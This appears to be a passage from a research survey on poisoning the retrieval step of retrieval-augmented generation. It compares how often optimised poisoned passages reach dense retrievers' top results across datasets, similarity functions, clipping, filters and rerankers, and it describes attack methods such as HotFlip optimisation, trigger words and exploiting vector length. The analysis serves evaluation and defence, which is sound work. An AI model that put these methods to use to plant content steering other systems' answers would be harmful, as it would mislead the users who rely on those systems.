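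If the passages worked only through similar training queries, one well-matched passage should have done nearly as well as all 50. With the nearest-query version, success fell only from 99.4% to 93.9% on NQ and from 100.0% to 97.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions are also about Wikipedia. It fell much further on ArguAna, from 69.6% to 23.5%, and on SCIDOCS, from 76.1% to 25.2%. The cluster version was within four points of the nearest-query version on every collection except FEVER, where its success rate was 82.3% compared with 63.9%.

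Zhong and colleagues conclude that the transfer does not simply come from overlap between training and test queries. The evidence supports this on ArguAna and SCIDOCS, where about two thirds of the successes needed a passage other than the one matched to the query. Many of the passages evidently score high against queries unlike those they were built for, partly because of the lengths of their vectors. But overlap probably still helps, since the matched passage does best on the collections most like NQ. A more direct test would use only the test queries that have no close neighbour in the training set.

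A trigger passage can also transfer between collections. Chaudhari and colleagues built one on MS MARCO and found that it appeared in the top 5 on NQ 100% of the time.

### Growing one collection

ArguAna and HotpotQA differ in their queries and subjects as well as their size. Qian came closer to isolating size by using the same NQ queries for every collection. The main collection of 361,000 passages included about 109,000 listed in DPR's data as relevant passages or hard negatives, plus a sample of Wikipedia. Qian made the larger collections by adding more Wikipedia passages to it, and the smallest by downsampling.

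| Collection size | Poisoned share | Ret-FR at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 13.6% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 15.4% |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 16.4% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 18.6% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 20.7% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 22.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 25.8% |

The failure rate nearly doubled as the collection grew 210-fold, rising about five percentage points for every tenfold increase. For collections of 5 million passages or more, Qian tested a sample of 1,500 queries, with a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows there are uncertain. The increase is consistent with the threshold argument, but three quarters of the attacks still succeeded in the largest collection.

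These figures also test the normal model, in which only the ratio $k/N$ matters, so doubling the collection should have the same effect as halving $k$. In Qian's results, halving $k$ from ten to five in the 361,000-passage collection raised Ret-FR by 7.8 points, while nearly tripling the collection, to 1 million passages, raised it by only 3.2 points. The likely reason is that the original collection already held many of the passages most relevant to the queries, so a random Wikipedia passage added afterwards is less likely to reach the top 10.

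Qian's attack also failed less often on the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages (18.7%) than on the NQ collection of 5 million (20.7%). The number of strong competing passages for each query therefore seems a better guide to the failure rate than the total number of passages.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests the effect of strong competitors more directly, by adding relevant text to existing collections. For most queries on the original NQ collection, only one of the top 5 passages contained the correct answer. In the expanded versions, more of them did, with higher similarity scores, and attack success fell consistently as the collections grew. These success rates are end-to-end, so part of the fall may have occurred in the reader, which received more correct text alongside the poisoned passage. The size of the change in Ret-FR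 is therefore unclear.

### Very small collections

Experimenters sometimes shrink a collection to save time, which can make it almost certain that a poisoned passage is retrieved. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. In their main experiment, the only ordinary passages they indexed were those the benchmarks link to these questions. For NQ, that left 115 to 127 ordinary passages, to which they added 100 poisoned ones, one per question. They compared five attacks and counted a success whenever any poisoned passage reached the top 5, even one made for another question.

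All five attacks scored 100% on NQ by this count. But nearly half the collection was poisoned, so five passages drawn at random would include at least one poisoned passage about 95% of the time. The benign threshold was also very low, because there was little more than one relevant passage per question and the fifth-best ordinary passage was usually about something else.

The MS MARCO collection had 9,139 ordinary passages, and five passages drawn at random would include a poisoned one only about 5% of the time. The attacks had success rates of 66% to 88% there, so the retriever was clearly ranking the poisoned text higher than chance would. Lu and colleagues warn against reading their results as measurements on the full collections, and note that their count doesn't show whether a question retrieved its own poisoned passage. They also varied the size of the HotpotQA collection from 1,000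 to 100,000 passages, but reported only end-to-end success.

Real systems can have small collections too. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a knowledge base of about sixty policy rules, in which a single injected rule made up 1.6% of the total. The system retrieved a poisoned rule for roughly 85% of prompts, a failure rate of about 15%. That result is meaningful for a system of this size, but it would be a poor estimate of the failure rate for the same text among millions of passages.

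### Which words can serve as triggers

A trigger attack needs a positive margin on queries that contain the trigger and a negative one on queries that don't. Chaudhari and colleagues simplify this condition by assuming the same benign threshold, $c$, for every query. The passage's vector then has to define a flat boundary with all the triggered queries on one side and all the others on the other. For some sets of queries, no such boundary exists. Suppose two queries without the trigger have the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 1), and one with the trigger has the vector (2, 1). The triggered query is exactly halfway between the other two, so its score against any passage is the average of theirs. A passage that scores above $c$ on the triggered query must therefore also score above $c$ on at least one of the others.

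Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea on 198 words from MS MARCO queries. For each word, they took 50 queries that contained it and 50 that did not, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier was almost perfect for nearly every word, so its accuracy could not predict which attacks would work. This is expected because a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 50 points in 768 dimensions, even if the grouping is arbitrary.

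They therefore used the distance between the two groups' average vectors to predict which trigger words would be viable. They ran the attack on the retriever for each word and called the word viable if the attack succeeded more than once, a cut-off they chose because it split the words roughly in half. The distance predicted viability reasonably well, especially for words with very large or very small distances.

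The cut-off is lenient, though. With the 25 test queries of the main experiments, a trigger would count as "viable" with only two successes, a Ret-FR of 92%. Since about half the words had at most one success, the low failure rates published for names such as "netflix" and "spotify" are a poor guide to how an arbitrary word would perform.

The distance also doesn't account for the benign thresholds, which differ from query to query, or for whether any real text has the required vector, though both affect retrieval. However, an attacker can compute it without the collection or the passage encoder. The two groups may differ in subject as well as in the trigger, so some of the distance may come from the subject. Comparing the same queries with and without the trigger would remove that difference.

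Even with a workable trigger, the attacker has to find a suitable text. When Chaudhari and colleagues made a passage by just repeating the trigger and adding their instruction to the reader, it never reached the top 5 for "xbox", "lebron james" or "netflix".

### Where to count the top k

Many systems change the search results before the reader sees them. They may filter out suspicious passages, remove duplicates, or rerank the list with a second model. Researchers should count poisoned passages in the final list to measure what the reader is exposed to, or straight after the search to measure the retriever alone. Both counts are useful, but researchers need to state which one they report.

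Fast vector search is often approximate, so it may miss some of the best-scoring passages. If it misses the poisoned passage, the attack fails despite a positive margin. If it misses an ordinary one instead, the effective threshold falls, and a poisoned passage with a slightly negative margin may reach the top results. Removing duplicates can also help the attacker, because dropping a repeated ordinary passage frees a place. But it can also reduce several near-identical poisoned passages to one, which lowers their precision but leaves Ret-FR unchanged if that one stays in the results.

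Systems also split long documents into passages before indexing them, and a split could separate the text designed to get retrieved from the text aimed at the reader. Chaudhari and colleagues avoided this by keeping their poisoned text shorter than the retriever's passage length. If the poisoned text is longer, the experimenter has to decide whether retrieving half of it counts as a success.

Many defences act between the search and the final list. *ProGRank* (2026) lists filtering, reranking, and masking or partitioning the retrieved text among existing approaches, and proposes a defence that adjusts the scores after the search. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a filter that hides the words contributing most to a passage's score and removes the passage if a language model assigns those words too low a probability. The system retrieves ten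 passages, applies the filter, and replaces any it removed with other similar passages.

Kim and colleagues report a filtering rate, the share of poisoned passages in the original top 10 that the defence removes. This rate can't be converted into Ret-FR. Suppose ten queries each retrieve five poisoned passages, and the defence removes four of each five. The filtering rate is 80%, but every query still has a poisoned passage in its results, so Ret-FR is 0%.

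The replacements can also be poisoned. Kim and colleagues compared their filter with one that removes passages with unusually long vectors. With DPR as the retriever, the vector-length filter had a negative filtering rate in four of nine tests, as low as −2.8%. A filter can't remove fewer than zero passages, so the results presumably contained more poisoned passages after filtering and replacement than before. A count on the final list would include the poisoned replacements.

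A filter that mistakenly removes ordinary passages also lowers the score that any remaining poisoned passage has to beat. Kim and colleagues' filter removed nearly all the poisoned passages in tests with DPR. But in the Phantom test on MS MARCO, it reduced nDCG@10, a measure of how well relevant passages are ranked, from 0.171 to 0.114 before any attack.

Reranking adds a second threshold. The retriever first selects a longer list of candidates, and a reranker that reads the query and passage together then chooses the final k. The poisoned passage has to score well enough with both models. Reranking can also help the attacker, since a passage that the retriever ranked fortieth may move into the top 10. Qian measured the overall effect on NQ with 361,000 passages, and also tested hybrid search, which combines BM25 with the dense retriever:

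| Pipeline | Ret-FR at k = 5 | Ret-FR at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense search | 23.2% | 15.4% |
| Dense search and reranker | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| Hybrid search | 31.9% | 20.8% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 45.3% | 32.7% |

The Ret-FR at k = 10 for the same attack on the same queries therefore ranges from 15.4% to 32.7%, depending on the pipeline. Two larger rerankers raised the rate for dense search to 31.1% and 31.6%.

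Qian had optimised these passages against the retriever alone. When the attack also accounted for the reranker's score, Ret-FR at k = 10 fell from 26.8% to 20.6% with dense search. With hybrid search, where the attack also used a word-matching score, it fell from 32.7% to 28.4%. Qian ran these adapted attacks only against the smallest reranker, so the higher rates for the larger rerankers may partly reflect an attack that wasn't designed for them.

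*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports a larger difference in end-to-end success. With GPT-4o as the reader, an attack that included the reranker in its objective succeeded 92.19% of the time, compared with 55.8% when the objective left the reranker out. Researchers who report a failure rate measured after reranking should therefore say whether the attack was designed to get past the reranker.

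## Vector length and the similarity function

The inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\lVert E_q(q)\rVert\,\lVert E_p(p)\rVert\cos\theta$$

In a dot product, the length of the query vector scales every passage's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length of the passage vector does, so a passage with a very long vector can outscore one that matches the query much better.

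In the toy Eiffel Tower collection, the passage on bakeries in Paris has the vector (0.2, 1.4) and scores 1.8, the lowest of the three. A vector three times as long in the same direction, (0.6, 4.2), would score 5.4 and come first, ahead of the passage on the tower's height, which scores 4.0. Under cosine similarity, either version scores 0.57 and comes last.

Length helps most in a universal attack, because no single direction is close to many different queries. Suppose four query vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. The best single direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. If the benign threshold is 0.7 for every query, a poisoned passage of length 1 in that direction scores 0.5 and fails on all four, while one of length 1.5 scores 0.75 and succeeds. Zhong and colleagues also argue that looking for long vectors is the better strategy, since an attacker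 can't bring the angle close to zero for a wide set of queries. Optimizing the HotFlip objective does this automatically, because a higher inner product improves the objective whether it comes from a smaller angle or a longer vector.

### How long the poisoned vectors are

Li and colleagues compared the vector lengths of poisoned and ordinary passages in ArguAna for two retrievers, Contriever and the more recent Dragon+. The last column below shows the cosine that a poisoned passage needs in order to match an ordinary passage of average length whose cosine with the query is 0.6.

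| Retriever | Ordinary length | Poisoned length | Ratio | Cosine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.04 | 0.12 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.08 | 0.56 |

The two retrievers produce vectors on different scales, so only the ratio is comparable. With Contriever, a poisoned passage can score as high as an ordinary one while pointing in a very different direction from the query. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so reaching 0.12 takes some optimisation, but far less than reaching 0.56.

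These passages come from Li and colleagues' experiment without queries. With Contriever, poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of ArguAna, or about one passage, gave an ASR@20 above 80%, but the attack had little effect on Dragon+. Li and colleagues say only that they "intuitively believe" length and robustness are related, and leave the question to future work. Contriever and Dragon+ differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether length and robustness are related.

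One query in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) shows how much vector length can raise a passage's score. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a stronger optimiser than HotFlip to build a poisoned passage for the MS MARCO query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name". With Contriever-MS, the poisoned passage scored 4.29 and the best ordinary passage 1.97. The query's own text, used as a passage, would score only 2.36. That copy has a cosine of 1 with the query, the highest possible, so the poisoned passage must have scored higher because its vector is longer, by a factor of at least 1.8. With E5, which uses cosine similarity, no passage can score above 1, and the poisoned passage for the same query scored 0.98 against 0.91 for the best ordinary one.

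### Clipping the vectors

Zhong and colleagues tested the role of length more directly, by limiting it. They took Contriever on NQ and shortened every passage vector longer than a limit $\alpha$ to that limit, leaving the others unchanged:

$$E_{\mathrm{clip}}(p)=E_p(p)\,\frac{\min\bigl(\lVert E_p(p)\rVert,\alpha\bigr)}{\lVert E_p(p)\rVert}$$

Their paper prints this fraction upside down, which would make long vectors longer. With a limit of 1.75, a vector of length 8.51 would grow to about 41. The results make sense only with the correct formula, so this is probably a misprint.

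As the limit approaches zero, all passage vectors end up with the same length, and passages are ranked as they would be by cosine similarity. In the table, ordinary accuracy means top-20 retrieval accuracy without an attack.

| Limit | Ordinary accuracy | ASR@20 | Ret-FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 2.25 | 52.4% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| 2.00 | 52.6% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 1.75 | 53.4% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
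| 1.50 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Approaching 0 (cosine) | 49.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Even the loosest limit stopped most of the attack. Zhong and colleagues favour a limit of 1.75, which they say reduces attack success by 99.4% and ordinary performance by 6%. Both are relative reductions, and accuracy falls by 3.3 percentage points. Full cosine similarity lowers accuracy by 6.9 points, probably because Contriever was trained with the inner product and the lengths of ordinary vectors carry some information about relevance.

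The clipping experiment is good evidence that these passages depended on the length of their vectors, but much weaker evidence that clipping would stop an attacker who knew about it. Zhong and colleagues don't report optimising any passages with clipping in place, and their 99.4% without clipping is identical to their main result with 50 passages, so they seem to have reused those. They had optimised these passages for a score that increases with vector length and then tested them with one that does not. An attacker who included the clipping limit in the objective would gain nothing from extra length and would search for a better vector direction instead.

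Ben-Tov and Sharif did adapt their attack to a related defence. On Contriever-MS, they removed every passage whose vector was longer than the longest ordinary one. They then built new passages with an objective that subtracts a penalty for length:

$$\max_{a}\ \ \bar q^{\top}E_p(a)-\lambda\lVert E_p(a)\rVert$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the target query vectors and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. After filtering, the new passages reached the top 10 for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks. Their unmodified attack had reached 99.9% without the filter. Adapting the attack therefore recovered only a small part of its success, although Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better balance between length and score would recover more.

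They also simulated an attack whose vector pointed in the ideal direction, exactly at the average target query, with a length at the 99th percentile of ordinary passages. Although its direction was presumably worse, the real poisoned text did better than this simulation on Contriever-MS, probably because its vector was longer.

### Attacks built for cosine similarity

A better test of cosine similarity is to attack retrievers designed to use it, with passages optimised for the same score. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked five cosine retrievers and four inner-product retrievers in this way. In single-query attacks on 50 MS MARCO queries, the poisoned passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers. Cosine similarity gave no protection against an attacker who knew the query and had the retriever's weights.

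HotFlip can also succeed when the similarity function ignores vector length. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) used it on BGE, a retriever normally run with cosine similarity. The poisoned texts had an average cosine of 0.771 with their target queries, and a single text exceeded the benign threshold for 92% of targets, a failure rate of 8%.

Queries that the attacker hasn't seen are harder to attack. The next table gives Ben-Tov and Sharif's ASR@10 on MS MARCO for a trigger attack with ten passages and a universal attack with 100. The trigger attack results are averaged over eight words, such as "potter" and "mortgage".

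| Retriever | Similarity | Trigger attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Inner product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Inner product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Inner product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

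Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that inner-product retrievers are more vulnerable than cosine retrievers. The trigger attack succeeded on an average of 79% of queries with the inner-product group and 52% with the cosine group, but the two Contriever models account for most of that gap. Without them, the inner-product average drops to 58%. Arctic, a cosine retriever, was also easier to attack in both experiments than either ANCE or mMPNet, which use inner product.

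The two MPNet models are the most similar pair in the table because they start from the same pre-trained network. The trigger attack succeeded about twice as often on the inner-product version, which fits the length explanation. But the models also differ in their training data and in how they combine token vectors into one passage vector, so the similarity function may not account for the whole difference.

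In some retrievers that use the inner product, an attacker can gain little from vector length. ANCE ends with layer normalisation, which rescales its output and should give all its vectors nearly the same length. In the single-query tests with ANCE, unoptimised text unrelated to the query scored 698 on average, and the poisoned passages scored 719, only 3% more. With Contriever, the scores were 0.46 and 3.45. Ranking by inner product in ANCE is therefore probably close to ranking by cosine.

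Ben-Tov and Sharif do not explain why an attacker can produce such long vectors with Contriever and not with mMPNet. The way the models combine token vectors may be part of the reason. Contriever averages them, and vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out, so an attacker could lengthen the average by choosing tokens whose vectors point the same way. ANCE, mMPNet and DPR each start from the vector of a single token, so an attacker can't use this method on them. This difference would also help explain why the vector-length filter that Kim and colleagues tested did so badly with DPR. Nobody appears to have tested the idea by changing only how a model combines token vectors.

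### Why some cosine retrievers are easier to attack

With length out of play, the attacker's success depends on how close one direction can get to many queries. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the query vectors, each scaled to length 1. The highest average cosine that any passage could have with them is the length of their mean:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\top}v=\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\right\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_i^{\top}u_j}$$

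The expression under the square root is the average cosine between pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself. If that average is 0.81, a passage can reach an average cosine of at most 0.9 with the queries. If it is 0.09, the limit is 0.3.

Retrievers differ greatly in how tightly they pack their vectors together. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that random pairs of texts have high cosine similarity under E5 but not under MiniLM, and that retrievers with more tightly packed vectors tended to be easier to attack. They present this as a correlation and leave its cause to future work.

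A high cosine with many queries does not by itself put a poisoned passage in the top results, because ordinary passages score higher too. In the single-query tests, unoptimised text unrelated to the query had an average cosine with the query of 0.685 under E5 and 0.016 under MiniLM, but it never reached the top 10 with either model. Tight packing helps the attacker only if it raises the poisoned passage's score by more than it raises the benign threshold.

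*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across seven retrievers on MS MARCO, the correlation between the average cosine similarity of random passage pairs and ASR@20 was 0.91. The analysis excluded Contriever because vector length would have distorted the correlation. But four of the seven retrievers had success rates below 1%, and the other three had rates between 6% and 10%, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between two small groups.

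### Changing only the similarity function

Switching the similarity function of a single retriever avoids many of these differences. Zou and colleagues did this for two versions of PoisonedRAG, their single-query attack. The black-box version puts the target question into the poisoned text instead of using gradients. The table gives F1 for the poisoned passages.

| Collection | Black-box, inner product | Black-box, cosine | White-box, inner product | White-box, cosine |
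|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Cosine similarity did not hinder the black-box version, which makes sense because copying the question brings the passage's direction close to the query's without making its vector unusually long. The white-box version did worse with cosine similarity on two of the three collections, but still got most of its passages into the results. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also found the inner product more vulnerable than cosine similarity, especially to white-box attacks, and suggests that the lack of normalisation gives attackers more room to optimise.

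*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found similar end-to-end success rates on NQ with either function, but these rates can stay the same when retrieval changes. In Zou and colleagues' white-box test on NQ, end-to-end success was 97% with both functions, even though F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.92.

Zhong et al. and Li et al. rank passages by inner product, while *ProGRank* scales the query and passage vectors to length 1 before taking their inner product. Readers therefore can't tell from a retriever's name how it ranked the passages. With the same Contriever weights, the same NQ queries and apparently the same poisoned text, the failure rate was 0.6% by inner product and 100% in the cosine limit.

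When researchers report a failure rate, they should specify the similarity function and any normalisation or clipping as part of the retriever. They should also report whether they optimised the poisoned passages for the similarity score they tested, and measure ordinary search accuracy with that same score.

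## Which queries the attack is aimed at

A failure rate depends on both the retriever and the queries. In the toy Eiffel Tower collection with k = 2, suppose an attacker knows that somebody will ask "how tall is the Eiffel Tower" and adds a passage that repeats the question almost word for word. If the retriever uses one encoder for queries and passages, the passage's vector is about the same as the query's, (2, 1), so the passage scores 5.0 and comes first. Another user then asks where to buy croissants in Paris, and this query has the vector (0, 2). The poisoned passage scores only 2.0, while the passages on bakeries and on the tower's builder score 2.8 and 2.4 and take the top two places.

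If a poisoned passage copies one query and reaches the top results only for that query, an experimenter who tests that query alone gets a Ret-FR of 0%. An experimenter who tests a thousand queries on varied subjects, including the copied one, gets 99.9%. The same retriever therefore looks much more resistant to attack in a universal test than in a single-query test.

When Zou and colleagues attacked Contriever on NQ, the passages they built for chosen questions took 96% to 100% of the top 5 places for those questions. Poisoned passages affected the results for fewer than 1% of the 1,000 NQ questions they had not targeted. That low rate does not show that Contriever resists poisoning, because on the same collection it returned at least one of Zhong and colleagues' 50 universal passages for 99.4% of test queries.

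### One known question

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer to it. Each poisoned passage combines text meant to get it retrieved with a short false text, written by GPT-4, meant to mislead the model that answers the question. The retrieval text is the question itself in the black-box version. In the white-box version, HotFlip starts from the question and changes its tokens to raise the passage's retrieval score.

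Zou and colleagues randomly selected 100 factual target questions from each collection, in ten rounds of ten with no repeats. They added five poisoned passages for each question and retrieved five passages, so F1 equals the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. The table gives F1 with the inner product as the similarity score.

| Collection | Version | Contriever | Contriever-MS | ANCE |
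|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Black-box | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| NQ | White-box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | Black-box | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MS MARCO | White-box | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These figures don't give an exact Ret-FR, but they do limit it. A question with one poisoned passage in its top 5 counts as a full success for ASR@5 and adds only a fifth of a success to F1. ASR@5 therefore can't be lower than F1, and

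$$\mathrm{Ret\text{-}FR}\le 100\%\times(1-F_1)$$

The failure rate is at most 1 − F1, and it equals 1 − F1 if the retriever returns either all five passages or none for every question. The lowest F1 in the table is 0.89, so no failure rate here exceeds 11%.

ANCE's failure rate varies widely with the queries targeted. When Li and colleagues reran the original universal attack with 50 passages, ANCE returned none of them in the top 20 for 65.5% of NQ test queries. For known questions on the same collection, the failure rate is at most 4%, even though only the top five results count. Some of this difference is due to the number of passages per query, since the single-query attacker uses five for each question and the universal attacker has 50 for all 3,452 test queries.

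Which retriever is more vulnerable can change too. On MS MARCO, Contriever-MS returned slightly more of the passages aimed at a single query than Contriever did, but Ben-Tov and Sharif's universal attack succeeded far less often on Contriever-MS (53.9%) than on Contriever (93.6%). The single-query evidence is thin, because the larger of the two gaps, 0.99 against 0.94, is only 25 places out of 500, which could all come from five questions.

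The passages also succeed partly because of their subject. Zou and colleagues inserted the false text without the retrieval part, and with Contriever, F1 was 0.48 on NQ, 0.36 on MS MARCO and 0.99 on HotpotQA. Fluent text about the right subject was enough to fill nearly every place in the top results on HotpotQA, so the perfect scores there are almost no evidence of what the retrieval part adds. On NQ, adding the question doubled F1.

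An attacker who knows a question in advance usually knows what someone will ask, but perhaps not the exact words. As a possible defence, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question and searched with those, leaving the poisoned passages unchanged.

| Collection | Black-box, original wording | Black-box, paraphrased | White-box, original wording | White-box, paraphrased |
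|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The failure rate for the copied questions on MS MARCO could now be as high as 30%. The optimised passages held up better than the copied questions on both NQ and MS MARCO, although the attacker tuned them to the original wording. A single-query test that uses only the original wording therefore tends to understate the failure rate against real users.

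### A word that many queries share

Kim and colleagues tested single-query and trigger attacks on the same two retrievers. They took 200 test queries from each of three collections and retrieved ten passages per query. For the single-query attack, they used PoisonedRAG's white-box method to make five passages for each query, or 1,000 per collection. For the trigger attacks, they made sets of only five passages, aimed at every query containing "iPhone", and appended that word to the test queries. They built one set with Phantom's method and another with AdvDecoding, which uses a language model to write more natural text.

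The table gives the total number of poisoned passages returned over the 200 queries, before any defence. Five per query would make 1,000. The paper's Contriever is listed here as Contriever-MS because it is the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The DPR model is the one trained on NQ.

| Retriever | Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | Single query (PoisonedRAG) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
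| Contriever-MS | Trigger (Phantom) | 964 | 934 | 910 |
| Contriever-MS | Trigger (AdvDecoding) | 203 | 215 | 94 |
| DPR | Single query (PoisonedRAG) | 773 | 903 | 773 |
| DPR | Trigger (Phantom) | 145 | 447 | 246 |
| DPR | Trigger (AdvDecoding) | 84 | 133 | 70 |

In every case, the trigger passages came up less often than the single-query passages, and Contriever-MS returned more poisoned passages than DPR. The gap between the retrievers depends heavily on which queries the attack targets. On NQ, Contriever-MS returned 1.3 times as many single-query passages as DPR, but 6.6 times as many Phantom passages. Testing only known queries would therefore make DPR look only slightly harder to poison. Kim and colleagues suggest DPR's separate encoders as one possible reason for its lower counts.

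Only some of these counts narrow the failure rate to a useful range. A query can return at most five of the trigger passages, so 964 appearances must involve at least 193 of the 200 queries, which means Ret-FR is at most 3.5%. DPR's 145 appearances on NQ could come from as few as 29 queries or as many as 145, so Ret-FR is between 27.5% and 85.5%. The 203 AdvDecoding appearances are even less informative. The failure rate would be near zero if one passage came up for nearly every query, and near 80% if all five came up for about 41 queries.

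Kim and colleagues give two reasons why a trigger is harder to target than a single query. Five passages have to work for every query that contains the trigger word, and queries containing "iPhone" also retrieve ordinary passages that mention iPhones, which raises the benign threshold. Both reasons are plausible, but the poisoned passages also differ in content. Those for single queries make a false claim about the query's subject, while those for triggers carry an instruction to refuse, which is unrelated to the subject.

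A further test on DPR suggests that content matters a great deal. When Kim and colleagues cut the optimised part of each passage to a single token, DPR still returned 282 single-query passages on NQ but no Phantom passages. With ten tokens, the counts were 678 and 5. The full-length Phantom passages had 128 tokens optimised for retrieval and the single-query passages had 30, so Phantom's lower counts in the main table can't be due to a shorter string.

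The test queries are also artificial, since a person would not type a question about a medieval king with "iPhone" added at the end. In a real question about iPhones, the other words also concern phones, which could help either the poisoned passage or the ordinary ones rank higher. The results cover only one trigger, and words differ widely in how well they work as triggers.

### No queries at all

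An attacker may be able to read the collection without knowing what people will ask. Li and colleagues grouped a collection's passages into clusters and built one poisoned passage for each cluster. They used the objective of the universal attack but replaced the queries with a sample of passages from the cluster. This can work only if a text that scores high against the passages also scores high against the queries people ask about them.

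Poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage in ArguAna and about six in FiQA, were enough to push ASR@20 above 80% for both Contriever and Contriever-MS. Li and colleagues tried shares up to 0.5% and report minimal impact on both versions of DPR and on Dragon+.

ArguAna is an easy case for this method because its queries are whole arguments, much like its passages. FiQA is a better test because its questions are short and its passages are much longer. The method's high success on FiQA is fairly strong evidence that an attacker can poison Contriever without seeing a query.

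Reading the target collection may even help an attacker more than having queries from elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues' 50 passages, optimised on NQ queries, reached Contriever's top 20 for 69.6% of ArguAna's queries, and Li and colleagues did better with about one passage built from ArguAna. This comparison is only suggestive, because the results come from two papers and the success of a single passage can vary a lot between runs.

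A budget stated as a share of the collection is easy to misread because 0.01% is one passage in ArguAna, about 270 in NQ and nearly 900 in MS MARCO. Li and colleagues chose ArguAna and FiQA because small collections kept the number of passages manageable. Their results don't show whether one or six passages would work as well in a collection of millions.

### Imitating the top-ranked document

An attacker who doesn't know the query might still know which document ranks first for it. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) describes an attack that uses only this document. It produces a text that means nothing to a reader but has nearly the same vector as the document.

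The top-ranked document usually scores above the benign threshold, so an imitation of it can score a little lower and still reach the top k. The attacker doesn't need to know the query, because a vector close enough to the document's will score about as well on any query.

The method changes the retriever's vectors for the document's tokens and uses a second network to turn the changed vectors back into text. It minimises

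$$L=L_{\mathrm{MSE}}-\min(L_{\mathrm{CE}},5)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ measures how far the vectors have moved and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ how much the new text differs from the original wording. The cap of 5 stops the second term from dominating.

Li and Lupart tested this on SimLM, a retriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, with up to 100 queries from each of six test sets. For each query they imitated the top-ranked document and checked whether the imitation reached the top 10 or top 50. They compared the method with a version of HotFlip aimed at the same document. The table shows their results converted to Ret-FR.

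| Test set | New method, k = 10 | New method, k = 50 | HotFlip, k = 10 | HotFlip, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, TREC 2019 queries | 56.6% | 20.9% | 31.8% | 23.3% |
| MS MARCO, TREC 2020 queries | 50.0% | 24.7% | 38.3% | 32.7% |
| NQ | 51.0% | 30.0% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Quora | 68.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 40.7% |
| FiQA | 63.0% | 35.7% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Touché-2020 | 57.8% | 36.7% | 55.1% | 45.6% |

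HotFlip missed the top 10 less often than the new method on all six sets, but the new method is faster and produces more natural text. Both methods failed far more often than white-box attacks on known queries usually do, although the white-box results come from other retrievers.

Li and Lupart's attack success rate differs from ASR@k. They count a success when the poisoned document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant one, which is easy if a query has many relevant documents. Touché-2020 averages 19 relevant documents per query, and the new method scores 98.6% there on their measure but gets the poisoned document into the top 10 for only 42.2% of queries. Quora averages 1.6, and the method scores 4.3% but reaches the top 10 for 32.0% of queries. Subtracting their success rate from 100% would give failure rates of 1.4% for Touché-2020 and 95.7% for Quora, but the poisoned document misses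 the top 10 for 57.8% and 68.0% of queries, respectively.

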